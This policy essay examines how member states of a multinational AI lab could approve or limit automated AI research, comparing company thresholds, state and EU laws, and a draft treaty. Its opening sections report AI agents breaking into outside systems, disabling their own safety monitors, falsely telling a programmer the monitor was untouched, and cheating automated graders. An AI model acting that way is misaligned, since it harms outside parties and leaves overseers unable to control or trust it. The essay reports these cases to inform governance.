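Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It had missed earlier chances to find out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several warning signs, including a security tool's alert on June 27. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, described weeks of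 silence after the discovery of the wiki incident, which closely resembled the run-up to the Hugging Face breach.

The Medicare breach matters most for the question of how far approval should extend, because the agent was working on a health research task, not AI research (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), but three other government systems may also have been affected. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to come forward (Kobie, 2026). He also raised the matter in a speech at the United Nations and directly with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). The breach became an international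 incident within a day of disclosure, although its direct effects were modest.

The two October cases had more mundane origins but were more worrying in one respect, because the agents weakened their own safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that both agents were doing internal coding jobs, one repairing a testing system and the other moving a program. Each considered whether to keep the monitoring in place and took a routine instruction as permission to weaken it. The second then falsely told the programmer that it had left the monitor alone. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but conceded that it had no "satisfying explanation". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not rank the cases among its most severe. The Korea Times'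 *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) added that the company had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of which combined overreach with deception. No agent in the 44 cases took effective steps to disable a monitor. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that frontier models in general are getting harder to oversee.

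Some of the published cases resemble Vaid's experiments. OpenAI's agents used an internal software store to swap notes, and one of them concluded that its task was impossible partly because other agents had left messages saying so. In another case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, and the AI model that graded its work marked some of its answers correct. Yoshua Bengio argued in September that automated graders may have rewarded this kind of cheating during training, which would make agents more likely to cheat again.

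### Which programmes need a vote

A lab's uses of AI differ in whether the models do AI research and in how much of the work people check. Combining these two differences gives four cases.

| | Staff check each result before anyone builds on it | Staff see little beyond summaries |
|---|---|---|
| **Models carry out AI research** | Agents propose and test changes to a training method; researchers go through every finding before the next round | Agents choose, run and interpret experiments for weeks, and their findings go straight into the next model |
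| **Models do other work, or only assist** | Routine tool use, such as a model writing a script that a chemist reads before running it | A thousand agents search for new protein designs over a weekend |

Routine tool use doesn't need a vote, and it needs few rules beyond ordinary security. But the October cases show that even a dull coding job can weaken a lab's monitoring, so no agent should be able to change the monitoring, whatever its task. Management can put that restriction in place on its own.

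AI research with little human review warrants a vote by member states. It starts the feedback loop and removes the people who might notice a mistake, and each problem makes the other worse. In Vaid's experiments, a cheat that fooled the automated checks mostly disappeared when the conversation ended. In an automated research programme, it could persist from one model to the next, and governments cannot easily undo that with a fine or a server patch. A single vote before the programme starts could set its size and the conditions under which it must stop.

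AI research under close review is harder to classify. People who check every finding catch many of the errors but also slow the research. Even so, research could go five times faster when people keep a fifth of the work, and that would matter a great deal to governments. They have reason to control the pace, but a standing limit such as a research compute cap would do that without a vote on any particular programme.

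Close review tends to become less thorough over time. At Anthropic, people already read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that the company's monitoring flags. A programme could start with researchers checking every result and, a few months later, have them skimming a digest without anyone having decided on the change. The founders would therefore need an auditable definition of close review, for instance that a named person has checked each result before another experiment relies on it. A second AI model should not count as that person. Vaid's reviewer was nearly perfect at spotting cheating, yet a third of the agents still cheated. One of OpenAI's automated graders tried on October 6 to file fraudulent reports of its own findings.

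Whether approval should cover agent programmes in general depends on the remaining case, agents that work on other science with little review. There is a reasonable argument that it should cover them. Member governments would own the multinational lab, and owners normally want a say in activities that could expose them to serious liability. If one of the lab's agents broke into the health system of a country outside the group, those governments would have to answer for it at the United Nations.

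But it's hard to see what a vote beforehand would have achieved. No government would have refused permission for a health research task. The cases that OpenAI published in September arose during training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Labs do both all the time. The number of agents would also be a poor trigger for a vote, because a single agent was enough to cause each of the October cases, whereas OpenAI described no trouble with 10,000 agents cut off from the live internet. OpenAI also went from a rumour to a solution in under five days, and a council would have struggled to circulate the documents for a vote in that time.

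An operating rule suits this case better. The member states could adopt it once, and the director could then start any programme that complied. The rule might require that agents work in isolation unless a named manager has approved outside access, that someone on duty can stop them at any hour, and that the lab tells its owners of any breach within days. The reporting requirement would have changed more in 2026 than a vote would have. It would have to cover more than some existing duties do, since The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* found that European rules miss misbehaviour that causes no security incident or measurable harm.

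Member states should still vote on two kinds of scientific programme. The first is work on a subject that is dangerous in itself, such as searching for flaws in other people's computer systems, though this would be dangerous with a small team too. The second is work that feeds back into the models. OpenAI called its mathematics run an evaluation of a model in training, and it moved the agents onto a further-trained version partway through. If the company had then trained its next model on the agents' 2.7 million messages, the run would also have been AI research, even though its subject was mathematics. A lab could avoid the vote quite easily if the definition covered only the subject of the agents' work and not how the lab used their output.

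### Better engineering or political consent

Many engineers would object that an agent that switches off a monitor is a fault to repair, and that asking ministers to consent to faults makes nobody safer. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI on problems with an unreleased model that staff were using inside the company. Ball wrote that the answer was "careful measurement and monitoring".

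In Vaid's experiments, seeing the system accept a cheat led nearly every GPT-5.6 Luna agent to cheat, but no Claude Opus 5.5 agent did, which suggests that developers can do a lot about the problem. Vaid also proposes practical remedies. Systems should accept code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see, and warnings should reach the team before they accept it. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 2 of 80 cheated after two warnings. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it internally. A council of governments would probably not have thought of these measures, and most took effect sooner than a council could have met.

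But engineering has weak points too. The monitoring tool worked on June 27, but people failed to act on its alert. OpenAI itself said in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". Until it has, someone must decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, however good the measurements are.

At OpenAI, management decides when to pause and resume training. In 2026 Altman told the reporter Alex Heath, in remarks that Mowshowitz reproduced, that the company had paused the training of Astra for two weeks and was holding back a larger run until new safeguards were ready. No outside body had to approve the pause, and none has to approve the larger run before it goes ahead. This seems acceptable for agents working on mathematics or DNA, as long as the owners hear promptly when something goes wrong,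 because the director can stop the programme and most of the damage stops with it. With unreviewed AI research, a director who resumes too early may build the mistake into every later model, and would be under pressure to resume from rivals who had not paused.

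## Where companies and current laws draw the line

Requiring a vote before unreviewed AI research begins is of little use unless everyone can tell when it has begun. The member states need a trigger, which is an event or measurement at which management must ask them before going further. AI companies have already tried to write such triggers for themselves, and lawmakers have mostly built on their work.

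### Three company thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI accepts either an early sign of this, an agent better than human research scientists, or a late sign, a full generation of model improvement (such as from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

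If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must protect it against theft and must reduce the risks sufficiently before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it plans no release, and it has promised to halt further development until it has specified them. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

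The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets two thresholds. A model reaches the first when Google's use of it has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the second when it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same total cost. Google runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches either threshold. Once a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) before any large internal deployment, and the company's own governance bodies judge that case.

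Anthropic has the most detailed definition and has revised it most often. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, a model crosses the threshold for automated research in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions. Anthropic must see or expect overall AI capabilities to progress twice as fast as it would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as in the fastest extended period it saw before AI contributed much. It must be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration.

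Doubling the rate of progress is a higher bar than it may seem, because progress compounds. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of research speed | A generation of progress in one fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Progress "substantially" faster than in the past | Twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation |
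| Test of replacement | An agent better than human research scientists | Does all the work of any Google AI team at similar cost | Replaces all research staff at up to five times the cost |
| Main consequence | Halt development until safeguards exist | Safety case before large internal use | Outside review, if the public risk report leaves out important evidence |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate | Internal governance bodies | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

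No company has announced that a model can fully automate its AI research. Anthropic's speed test is the numerical test closest to being met, but the company decided in September 2026, and again in November, that its latest models had not met it.

OpenAI promises the strictest response but sets the highest threshold. It would halt only after research has become about five times faster or an agent has outperformed its scientists. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of research speed, but reaching it obliges the company to do little. Anthropic recommends that any developer at that point make a strong argument that its models won't cause catastrophe. It does not commit to doing so alone, because if careful companies stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. It has promised to delay if it is clearly ahead of every competitor, or if all its competitors with such models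 have strong safety measures and it does not.

A multinational lab would have the same worry about rivals, but it doesn't have to reach the same result. Its member states could agree to decide whether to proceed once automation reaches a moderate threshold. They might still go ahead if competition seemed to require it, but they would have made that choice themselves.

### How Anthropic measures its own progress

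Anthropic relies mainly on its staff's daily experience to judge whether a model could replace its researchers. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.1, reported in September that the model did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was and repeated actions that weren't working.

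Anthropic also has a test called CoBench, which gives a model the code, logs and staff messages from a past moment in the company's history. The model has to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved, and a second model compares its answer with the real cause. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. Older tests are no longer useful because recent models beat the best human results on many of them.

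METR's outside tests seem to support Anthropic's verdict on replacement. METR had ten working days of access to Mythos 5.1, scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one Anthropic employee. It found the familiar gap between tasks with a clear score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and open-ended research, where the model fell short of experts. METR (2026) again thought full automation unlikely with the next version, Mythos 5.2, though it found that the model had improved substantially on tasks with checkable answers.

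Anthropic's verdict on speed is harder to accept. Its main public measure is a benchmark index like the one METR used. Recent models lie above the old trend, but Anthropic interprets this as a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the usual rate. Only a handful of models have come out since then, so it is hard to tell a jump from a lasting acceleration. The company's other measures are mostly secret, and it concedes that they lag, so it would have difficulty noticing a very recent acceleration. METR's own estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, which is hard to distinguish from 2 with this kind of measurement.

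In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, published in November, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's decisions on biological weapons and misalignment but objected to this one. Mowshowitz thinks the company gathers a great deal of data and then decides by intuition, which works most of the time. This harsh criticism has some support. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR examined the case Anthropic had made in February, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR concluded that the case did not adequately support the finding of very low risk, in part because Anthropic had not dealt properly with research speeding up before full automation.

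An experienced team's judgment has some value, and nobody has a better way to measure the whole job. But a government voting on this evidence should know that the finding rests on that judgment, even though the rule uses the number 2. Staff who own shares in the company are deciding whether an estimate of 1.9, with a wide margin of error, is less than 2.

### How the line has moved

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, was closer to a reserved decision than anything it has now. It defined capability levels and the protection each required, and committed the company to pause if the protection was not ready in time, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In October 2024, Anthropic added a specific threshold for AI research. In March 2025, it split that threshold in two: the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the ability to speed up AI progress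 dramatically.

The entry-level line lasted less than a year. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the entire policy with one that had no entry-level line. A model crossed the new line only if it could replace all the research staff or double the pace of progress.

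Anthropic has since changed the speed test twice. In April it clarified that doubling meant doubling overall progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that a lab would not cross the threshold if AI only kept its progress from slowing. For example, if easy ideas were running out and a lab's progress would halve without AI, AI that kept progress at its old rate would double the lab's speed compared with what it would have been, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may just stay steady. It added that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

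Each change has a respectable reason, and Anthropic recorded all of them in public. The July reasoning also fits the growth model, where what matters is whether each doubling comes sooner than the last. But in the steady case, where doublings do not come sooner, a lab would still depend on its models for half its progress, and its staff might understand little of how the work was done. Governments worried about oversight would want to know this, and a test of speed alone would not detect it.

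The changes also shifted the burden of proof. From October 2024, Anthropic had to make a positive case that its models were sufficiently far from the line. Under the present wording, a model crosses the line when the company determines that it has, so Anthropic can now carry on when the evidence is unclear, whereas the old rule required caution.

OpenAI's recent handling of cyberattack capability shows that a company can act while experts still disagree if it does not have to prove that a model has crossed a threshold. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI was treating its newest model as High at the time. But when it assessed a model more advanced than GPT-5.6 Sol, it immediately announced that it "cannot rule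 out" Critical capability.

### What the law requires before internal use

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers' internal use of their own models. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risks of internal use, one of which is that a model gets around its overseers. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

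The office can read all this, but it has no power to test the model or forbid its use. California also does not define how much automated research is too much. The developer sets its own thresholds in a published framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The developer can change the framework, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days if the change is material.

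For this reason, the company policies carry more legal weight than the word "voluntary" suggests. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework, based on its *Preparedness Framework*, to show how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. Anthropic uses the same two-part test for automated research in its legal compliance document as in its scaling policy, so any vagueness in the policy's test carries over to the compliance document.

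New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The bill that passed the legislature in June 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators dropped this ban, the only provision that might have stopped a deployment, when they brought the text into line with California's.

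The European Union has more power, but mainly over products. Its AI Act covers the largest general-purpose models, and companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including development, and the capabilities they should consider include automating AI research. They send their safety framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict it or take it off the market.

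Those powers largely do not cover a model that never goes on the market. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic already had an internal model that was apparently stronger than the best it sold, and that it did not plan to release it.

| Law | Does a government hear about internal use? | May it test the model? | May it block internal use beforehand? |
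|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes, in regular summaries of the lab's own assessments | No | No |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Yes, through the lab's framework and incident reports | No | No |
| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Partly, through the framework and reports on marketed models | Yes, once the model is on the market | No |

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law, the *Advanced AI Framework*, which lists automated research among the risks that testing should cover. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from developing, storing or using a model as well as from deploying it, so the definition covers internal research. The law would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026).

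The spending test would matter a lot for a multinational lab, because California's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A lab funded by government contributions that sold little might spend billions and still fall below that figure, depending on how the law treats the contributions. It could then have lighter duties than the companies it was founded to compete with. The founders should therefore write their own notice requirements into the lab's charter rather than assume existing law will supply them.

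Anthropic would go further than any of these laws in principle. In its scaling policy, it argues that the best arrangement would probably be a form of expert approval, in which third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. No law yet gives third parties the final word on a developer's safety arguments.

### A year of small steps

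Suppose a lab's AI models choose 20% of its experiments at the start of January and 90% at the end of December. The share rises by about six percentage points a month, one research team at a time. Over the same year, the lab's rate of progress climbs steadily from 1.2 to 2.4 times its rate before AI help. Almost everyone would say the lab had automated its research that year, but the existing thresholds would register the change very unevenly.

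| Threshold | When it registers the change |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Possibly before January, since useful research assistants come early |
| OpenAI, Critical (late sign) | Never, because 2.4 is far below 5 |
| Google DeepMind, faster progress | Whenever management considers the speed-up "substantial" |
| Google DeepMind, full automation | Probably never, because people still choose some experiments |
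| Anthropic, replacement of staff | Never, for the same reason |
| Anthropic, doubled progress | End of August at the earliest, with two thirds of experiments chosen by AI |

The end-of-August date assumes perfect measurement, which no lab has. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. If this lab's uncertainty is proportionally as large, the date depends almost entirely on who has to prove what, even with the same rule, number and evidence. If the threshold applies as soon as the lab can no longer rule out that progress has doubled, it applies in mid-February, when AI chooses less than 30% of experiments. If the central estimate has to reach 2, it applies at the end of August. If the lab must be confident that progress has doubled, the threshold isn't reached by the end of the year.

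When founders negotiate the rule, whether the figure is 1.5 or 2 may therefore matter less than how sure management must be of a speedup before it has to ask. "Management must ask once it cannot rule out a doubling" is much stricter than "management must ask once progress has doubled", and the two are easy to confuse in a draft. The stricter form will sometimes trigger an unnecessary vote. In this example it triggers one ten months before the lab is nearly automated, when a vote would disrupt little because there is not yet much to stop.

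Current law would not help governments spot the trend much better than the company thresholds would. California would get about four summaries over the year, and a careful official might notice the trend if the lab's assessments mentioned it. The AI Office would learn of it mostly through a model the lab decided to sell. The lab would not have needed approval from anyone outside it.

### Whether any trigger can hold

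A critic could reasonably conclude that tying a vote to a threshold is hopeless, because a lab can approach any threshold so slowly that no single step seems worth a vote, and can change the threshold if it gets there. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects the company to do this when a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a similar change to the threshold for biological weapons, from AI that could "significantly help" people make novel weapons to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic reports that its models may give significant help but do not meet the new definition.

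A slow approach to a threshold would be easier to see with several indicators. The lab could record what share of experiments AI chooses, what share of results a named person has checked, how much computing power goes to research, and how fast its models are improving. Any one of these is easy to manipulate. If the rule counts experiments "chosen by AI", for example, a lab can keep the reported share at zero by having its models rank fifty candidates and an engineer click the top one. It would be harder to hide that engineers accept 99% of the first choices unchanged, so the lab should record that too. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder consequences, might be sensible.

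More indicators also mean more false alarms. A research team that starts a new kind of experiment could change two of them in a week. A change in one indicator should probably trigger a report, and only a combination of changes a vote.

With periodic renewal, member states don't need to identify the moment a programme crosses a line. They would approve it at a stated level of automation for, say, six months, and the permission would then lapse. In the example, they would look again at the end of June and find that AI chose 55% of experiments, up from 20%. The change is plain over six months, even though no single week's change would have prompted a review. Member states could also require a new vote whenever the share has risen 20 points since the last one, which would mean votes at 40%, 60% and 80%. A director couldn't avoid these votes by automating slowly, because the rise is measured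 from the last approval rather than from week to week.

Anthropic already publishes a risk report every three to six months, so the timetable is realistic. The weakness is that after renewing a programme three times, a council will tend to renew it again out of habit, and stopping work that hundreds of people depend on is harder than never starting it. If a lapsed permission returned the lab to the last approved level instead of shutting everything down, members could refuse renewal without causing a crisis.

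Someone other than the director should also do the measuring. The article *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI had outside evaluators for biological, cyber and deception risks in its GPT-5.5 safety document, but none for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI never defined a "superhuman research-scientist" or said what protection at the Critical level would involve. A company has very wide discretion if it leaves a term undefined and also decides when a model meets it.

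Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are a fair starting point. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff, and they see the full report except where the law prevents it. But the review is compulsory only when a model has crossed the threshold and the public report leaves out important evidence. That is too late, because a reviewer is most needed while people still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold. The company also allows 30 days for the review and sends the reviewer the report at about the same time as its board receives it, after its executives have made their decision. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board, can demand an outside review at any time, but The Next Web found that it had not asked for one.

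METR was able to publish its doubts about Anthropic's August report, but those doubts did not change what Anthropic could do. In a multinational lab, the evaluator could report to the member states before they vote, and management would have no right to edit or redact the report. That would improve the evidence about who chose an experiment more than the evidence about the overall speed of progress.

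None of this helps if management can rewrite the definition. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company needs some way to change the definition, because nobody in 2024 could have written one that would still make sense in 2026. A multinational lab would need this too, but its member states could keep the power to approve changes for themselves. Management would propose a new wording and explain which current models that wording would let through, and the old wording would stay in force until the members adopted the new one.

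## The draft "Intelsat for AGI" treaty

Member states can keep powers like these only if the lab's founding treaty grants them. The most concrete published draft of such a treaty is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than human experts. MacAskill models the treaty on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites in the 1960s. He calls the draft a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, but wanted to give critics something specific to examine. Oddly, the draft tightly restricts automated AI research outside the project but hardly restricts it inside.

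### Members, contractor and votes

The treaty would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the world's chip industry depends on them. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, which is just as essential, to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries and very large companies could buy shares.

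The project would hire one or more private companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to manage it, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. These companies would bring their own working methods. Claude already led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, so if the project hired Anthropic, its research would be partly automated from the first day, before any government had voted on the automation.

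Votes would be weighted by ownership, unlike at the physics laboratory CERN, where each state has one vote. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would be for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy some of it, but only countries could vote.

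Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. A short list of major decisions needs two thirds of the votes. In the plan's summary, these decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The treaty text in the appendix omits this second requirement without explanation. The omission may be a mistake, but the other founders' influence depends heavily on that requirement.

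### The nine major decisions

The treaty text lists nine major decisions. None of them mentions automating the project's own research, though a few could touch on it.

| Major decision | Could it cover automated AI research? |
|---|---|
| Which company develops the AI | Through conditions in the contract |
| Limits on the "model spec", which sets out how the AI should behave | Only if they told the AI to refuse unapproved research |
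| When to deploy a model | Possibly, depending on what "deploy" means |
| Whether a private company may own and sell the technology | No |
| When to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | No |
| Whether to turn away a willing new member | No |
| Whether a non-member is in good standing | No |
| Amendments to the treaty | Yes, by adding it to this list |
| Enforcement of the project's agreements | Mainly against members' work outside the project |

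Under the draft treaty, a member may train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations only if the project approves. The member must also accept oversight to verify that it is not giving the model the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D".

One reason to treat the project differently is that a government that signed the treaty would already have accepted that the project would eventually automate its research, since AI that can do all economically useful work can also do AI research. MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly so that it can do this carefully. Without a close rival, it could slow down or pause for a few months while its AI was improving fast. But the decisions about when to start automating research and when to slow down are not on the list, so the United States could make both alone. If nobody put them to a vote, the contractor would probably decide.

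The rule for outside projects is also weaker than it looks. It covers only training, so a member's company could still automate research with a smaller model or one it already had. Approving an outside training run is not a major decision either, so the United States could approve an American company's run on its own. The company would still have to accept oversight, but enforcement needs two thirds of the votes, and the other members together could never have more than 48%.

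### Whether "deploy" covers use inside the lab

Members who wanted a vote on automated research would probably start with the phrase "when to deploy a model". The contractor would reply that a company deploys a model when it offers it to customers. The items about releasing weights and selling the technology support that reading, because they also concern people outside the project. The members could answer that AI companies routinely speak of internal deployment, and that the treaty does not limit the word to customers. Either reading is reasonable, so the founders should define "deploy" in the treaty.

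Even the broader reading would give members little control, because they would vote only once on each model, when staff first began to use it. If a model started as a coding assistant in March and was choosing most of the lab's experiments by September, members would not vote again, since the lab would have deployed nothing new. The rule might not cover a model still in training, such as the one OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

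A better route is the clause requiring development to follow a "responsible scaling policy" that members adopt by two thirds of the votes. Companies' policies of this type already set thresholds for automated research, so members could adopt a policy that requires a new vote before the contractor passes a stated level of automation.

But the treaty doesn't oblige them to. Members could adopt Anthropic's current policy word for word, and the company's executives would then decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The treaty also doesn't specify whether work must wait until members have agreed on a policy, or who may revise it later. The power to revise could matter more than the original text, given how often Anthropic has revised its own policy. The clause mentions only voting shares, so a country with two thirds of the votes could write the policy by itself.

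Members could instead put limits in the developer's contract, since the choice of developer is a major decision. They would have the most influence before signing, because a threat to replace the developer would be hard to believe once it had the models, the staff and the computers.

### Who could pass a vote

If starting automated research is an ordinary decision, the United States can approve or block it alone. If it is a major decision, the result depends on who buys the 23% of equity for sale and whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. The table assumes that voting countries get one vote per percentage point of equity they hold, and that shares held by companies or not yet sold don't count toward the total. "Two thirds" means two thirds of all votes, including those of countries that abstain.

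| Who can vote | Total votes | US share | Further votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, countries in good standing, and countries that bought the whole 23% | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Founders, and countries that bought the whole 23% | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

When every share carries a vote, the nine founders hold 67% of the votes, just above the required 66.7%. If no other country supported them, any founder could block the decision, even one with only half a percent of the votes.

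If companies buy the whole 23%, the United States holds 52 of 77 votes and passes the two-thirds test alone. The same is true on the project's first day, before anyone has bought anything. But the American share would fall below two thirds if countries bought just over one of the 23 points. If the countries in good standing had no votes, countries would have to buy more than 11 points to have that effect. It seems likelier that those in good standing have no votes, since the treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and not of good standing.

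Adding automated research to the list of major decisions might change nothing at first. Under the treaty text, the United States would probably begin with more than three quarters of the votes and could approve the programme even if every other member objected. Only the summary's rule, which requires six of the nine founders to agree, would prevent that.

Under that test, the United States would need the support of five of its eight partners, regardless of who had bought the shares. The other Five Eyes countries supply only four, so at least one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would have to agree. Those four could also block a decision together. Under any of these rules, the United States could veto any major decision, including approval of automated research.

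The summary includes two physical safeguards. If the technology allows, the founders would each hold part of an encrypted copy of the model's weights, and six of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. Without their agreement, nobody could use the model for AI research or anything else. Once the model was running, though, the encryption would not limit what it was used for, whether repairing a program or designing its successor. The data centres would also have kill switches, to which all nine governments had access. If one government could use them alone, it would have a veto, but using it would shut down everything. MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse such switches, and suggests that each founder might instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy those.

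### How the real Intelsat voted

The original Intelsat started with an even more dominant member. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reprints the 1964 treaty, which gave the United States 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the American share at 60.1%, but the treaty's figures add up to 100% only if that share is 61%. New members could reduce each existing member's share by at most 17%, so the American share could never fall below 50.6%.

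Fourteen kinds of decision needed American consent and another 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so at least one European country had to agree. For decisions on the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches in the system's first phases, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without a decision. If the Europeans stayed united, they could therefore delay these decisions for 60 days, but they could not block them if Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the United States.

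MacAskill's list is shorter, and the most important thing it leaves out is spending. Intelsat's members had no separate vote on whether to do a particular kind of research, and its manager planned and ran the development work. But members had to approve the budget in each major category and every contract above $500,000, which was 0.25% of the system's expected $200 million cost. A lab that automated its research would probably need a great deal of computing power. Members would have had to approve that as a large budget item under Intelsat's rules, even if nobody had foreseen automated research when writing the treaty. Under the new draft, the United States could approve the budget alone.

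Intelsat's manager was the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, a private company set up under a 1962 American law. COMSAT also cast the American votes, which gave it a majority on the committee that supervised it. Abbott Washburn, who later led the American delegation in talks on Intelsat's future, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that COMSAT had a veto and really controlled the organisation. The new draft is better in this respect, because the American government would vote and a separate company would do the work. Still, an American contractor that wanted to automate its research would need to persuade only its own government, which might want the same thing.

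Intelsat's members seldom decided matters by formal vote. The treaty required them to seek unanimity, and according to Forethought they made most decisions unanimously. This record makes deadlock seem less likely, although smaller members may have agreed because they saw no point in objecting.

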